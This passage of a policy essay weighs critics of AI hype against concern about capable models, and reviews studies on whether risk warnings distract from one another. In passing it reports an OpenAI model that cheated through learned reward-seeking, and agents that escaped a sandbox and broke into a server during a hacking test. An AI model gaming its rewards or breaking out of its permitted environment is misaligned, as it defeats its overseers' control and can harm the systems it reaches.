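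The Parrots authors responded within days in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with the letter's call for watermarking, which they had raised in 2021, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms already happening. Their examples were the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the growing power of a few people. They wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce.

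The critics also argued that exaggerating what AI can do is itself dangerous, because people then trust its output too much and blame the machine for decisions its builders made. Kempt and Lavie have almost the opposite worry, about underestimating the models. Both worries can be valid, since the same person can trust a chatbot's answers too much and take too few precautions against an agent.

Margaret Mitchell replied separately that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

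Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR developed the argument in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Their list of real dangers included deepfake pornography and misinformation, so they weren't asking anyone to ignore misuse. But they called machines "going rogue" a fantasy and compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls. An official who followed their advice would have seen no reason to test whether agents could escape from a sandbox, although the British government funded such tests anyway.

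This reply, like the charge against Hanna and Bender, assumes that talk about one danger can distract from another. If warnings about extinction can distract regulators from wage theft, then calling models parrots can distract them from hackers. Hanna and Bender could answer that attention to a real danger isn't a distraction, however much the danger gets. The disagreement would then be about which dangers are real, and for agents that depends on what models can do.

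In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant disputed Kagan-Kans's account of the politics. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, and majority support for AI laws in states such as New York and California. He also cited the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. He gave the left much of the credit, though he said AI executives had also tried hard to alarm people.

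Merchant's examples count against the idea that criticism from the left has reduced overall demand for regulation. They are less relevant to misuse and agents, because most concern work, energy or copyright. The podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) introduces Merchant as someone who sees bosses using new technology as leverage over workers. For that danger to arise, a manager only has to believe, or pretend to believe, that software can replace people.

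In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, though she found Merchant's reply persuasive. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 groups that campaigns for AI laws in California on the assumption that AI will have profound effects. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether the left's sceptics are right about AI's intelligence, because the technology is already changing society. But she thinks dismissing AI is a liability, because people can't build a movement around something they have called unimportant.

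Bracy is right that a law against automated firing doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but other decisions depend mainly on what a system can do. A hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to its patient records has to know what the agent could do with that access if it ignored its instructions.

Gita Jackson's reply to Kagan-Kans in Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, comes close to proving his point. Jackson wrote that predicting the next piece of text is "exactly as simple as it sounds", however many times a machine does it. Jackson's evidence that models can't reason was that they often miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". That error shows that a model can fail at something a child can do, but not whether the same model could break into a company's network. Jackson's stronger argument was about who profits from AI and who loses work,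 and it would hold even if the models reasoned perfectly.

### What the critics' measures would have prevented

The measures that "Stochastic Parrots" recommended show what it neglected better than its wording does. Some would have helped against dangers it hardly discussed. The table gives rough judgements, based on how the harms of the past few years came about.

| Measure | Mass-produced fake text | Help with cyberattacks | Agents acting outside instructions |
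| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documenting training data | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| Watermarks and labels | some effect | almost none | almost none |
| Making builders liable | some effect | some effect | considerable effect |
| Planning for failure and misuse | some effect | depends on expectations | depends on expectations |
| Using only as much data as one can document | large effect | large effect | large effect |

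A record of the training text can help researchers trace a stereotype or a leaked address to its source. It wouldn't have explained why OpenAI's research model cheated, because the model learned to do that from rewards during later training. A record of the training tasks and the rewarded behaviour would have been much more useful. The critics didn't ask for one, though it would be a natural extension of their demand.

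Watermarks would make it easier for a social network to find hundreds of fake comments written with the same model. They would do little against a group that runs its own model without a watermark, as the Chinese programme to silence critics could have done. They also wouldn't make a cyberattack harder, since a server runs malicious code even if it is watermarked. Labels may also do little against persuasion, because chatbots in experiments changed people's minds despite disclosing what they were trying to do.

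Liability would have helped most with agents, because a company that has to pay for a break-in has a reason to stop a suspicious test. But it works only if someone can identify the company, and it works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

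In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues also recommended a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines, before starting a project, that it has failed and works backwards to find out why. They suggested this as a way to consider a model's worst performance as well as its average. An OpenAI team that imagined its agents escaping might have noticed the shared software service and the impossible tasks, and prevented the break-in.

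However, a pre-mortem can only uncover failures the team can imagine. People who think of a model as a parrot will imagine it insulting a customer or inventing a fact, but probably not taking over a server. So a low opinion of the models would have made pre-mortems, one of the critics' best proposals, less effective against the harms they missed.

Bender and colleagues' most drastic proposal was that developers should collect only as much data as they could thoroughly document within their budget. Developers who followed this rule strictly would have built much smaller models, which would almost certainly have been too weak to attack anyone's network. They would also have been too weak for most of what people now use language models for. The pause that the open letter asked for might also have delayed these dangers, but only while it lasted. The critics and the campaigners they attacked were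 closer on whether to build ever larger models than their argument in 2023 suggested.

Other measures make sense only to people who expect models to be competent. They include testing for dangerous abilities before release, blocking requests about viruses and limiting who can use a model. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos in April 2026 and gave selected corporations early access to develop defences against hacking. The 2021 paper's advice to watch for dual uses could have led to similar safeguards, but the paper concentrated on fake text. Mitchell, one of its authors, later called for limits on what models can do when she argued against fully autonomous agents.

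### Whether attention is scarce

If one warning about AI crowds out another, hearing about one danger should make people less concerned about another. The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), who tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. Critics such as Hanna and Bender accuse others of causing this distraction, which is the opposite of the charge against the critics themselves.

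Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Not every experiment included all three questions.

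The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The rise was smaller in the third experiment, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

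One result favoured the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

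Rating scales may hide competition between warnings, because a participant can rate every danger as serious, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after participants read a few short passages, whereas the parrot image has circulated for years.

Hoes and Gilardi's data could still help answer the reverse question, whether reading about immediate risks makes people less worried about catastrophe. One group read only about immediate risks and could be compared with the control group. The article charts both groups' ratings for the third experiment but reports no test of the difference. The data are public, so other researchers could run one. That comparison would test only whether the risks compete for attention. It wouldn't test the false reassurance that Kempt and Lavie fear, because a story about biased AI doesn't tell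 its readers that AI is incompetent.

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post, also uses evidence from 2023 to examine whether extinction warnings hurt work on present harms. Its author works in AI governance, is closer to the people worried about extinction, and calls each piece of evidence weak. President Biden's order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although extinction had been in the news for months. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR another $1.1 million in August. In a simple statistical model of Google searches, more interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Bender and fewer for copyright, but most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

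Organisations with a fixed agenda do have to choose which risks to cover. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to existential risk, according to the same post. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report also left out bias and the environment. In both cases, the critics' subjects lost space to dangers from powerful AI, the opposite of what their accusers allege.

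Policymakers can treat talk of doom as a distraction from present dangers and still prepare for misuse by competent attackers. Britain's House of Lords decided that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The immediate security risks described alongside that finding included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

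Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument, according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He thinks the people working on AI ethics and those working on AI safety have benefited from each other's influence on policy, even though they generally don't want to work together. Bracy describes a friendlier relationship. She helped write a joint declaration with religious leaders, bereaved parents and right-wing influencers at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, whose letter the Parrots authors had attacked in 2023.

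The forum post that quotes Narayanan claims that concerns about AI ethics have given the word "safety" such a bad name in Washington that officials rarely listen to warnings about extinction, although they are willing to consider the risk once someone gets the chance to explain it. This would be guilt by association rather than a shortage of attention. The post includes no measurement of the effect, and a commenter pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's result can't simply be reversed.

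Warnings about familiar harms may make people more receptive to other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long. They report that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a campaigner worried about dangerous agents might do better to start with harms people already recognise. People could still be falsely reassured, because someone can be very concerned about AI and still think it can't do much.

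Nobody on either side of this dispute has measured the effect that the critics' opponents allege, and the experiments on distraction tested something else. A direct test would be fairly cheap. One group would read that chatbots make errors because they join words together without understanding them, while another would read about the same errors with no claim about understanding. Both would then decide what an AI agent may access on a work computer. If the first group gave the agent more access, the parrot explanation would be making them less careful.

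The parrot image probably had little to do with the failures at OpenAI in 2026, since the company was running its test to find out how well its models could hack. False reassurance is more plausible in organisations that use agents but have no testers of their own, and among readers of the magazines that Kagan-Kans quoted. Those readers' support could have helped to pass stricter rules on agents.
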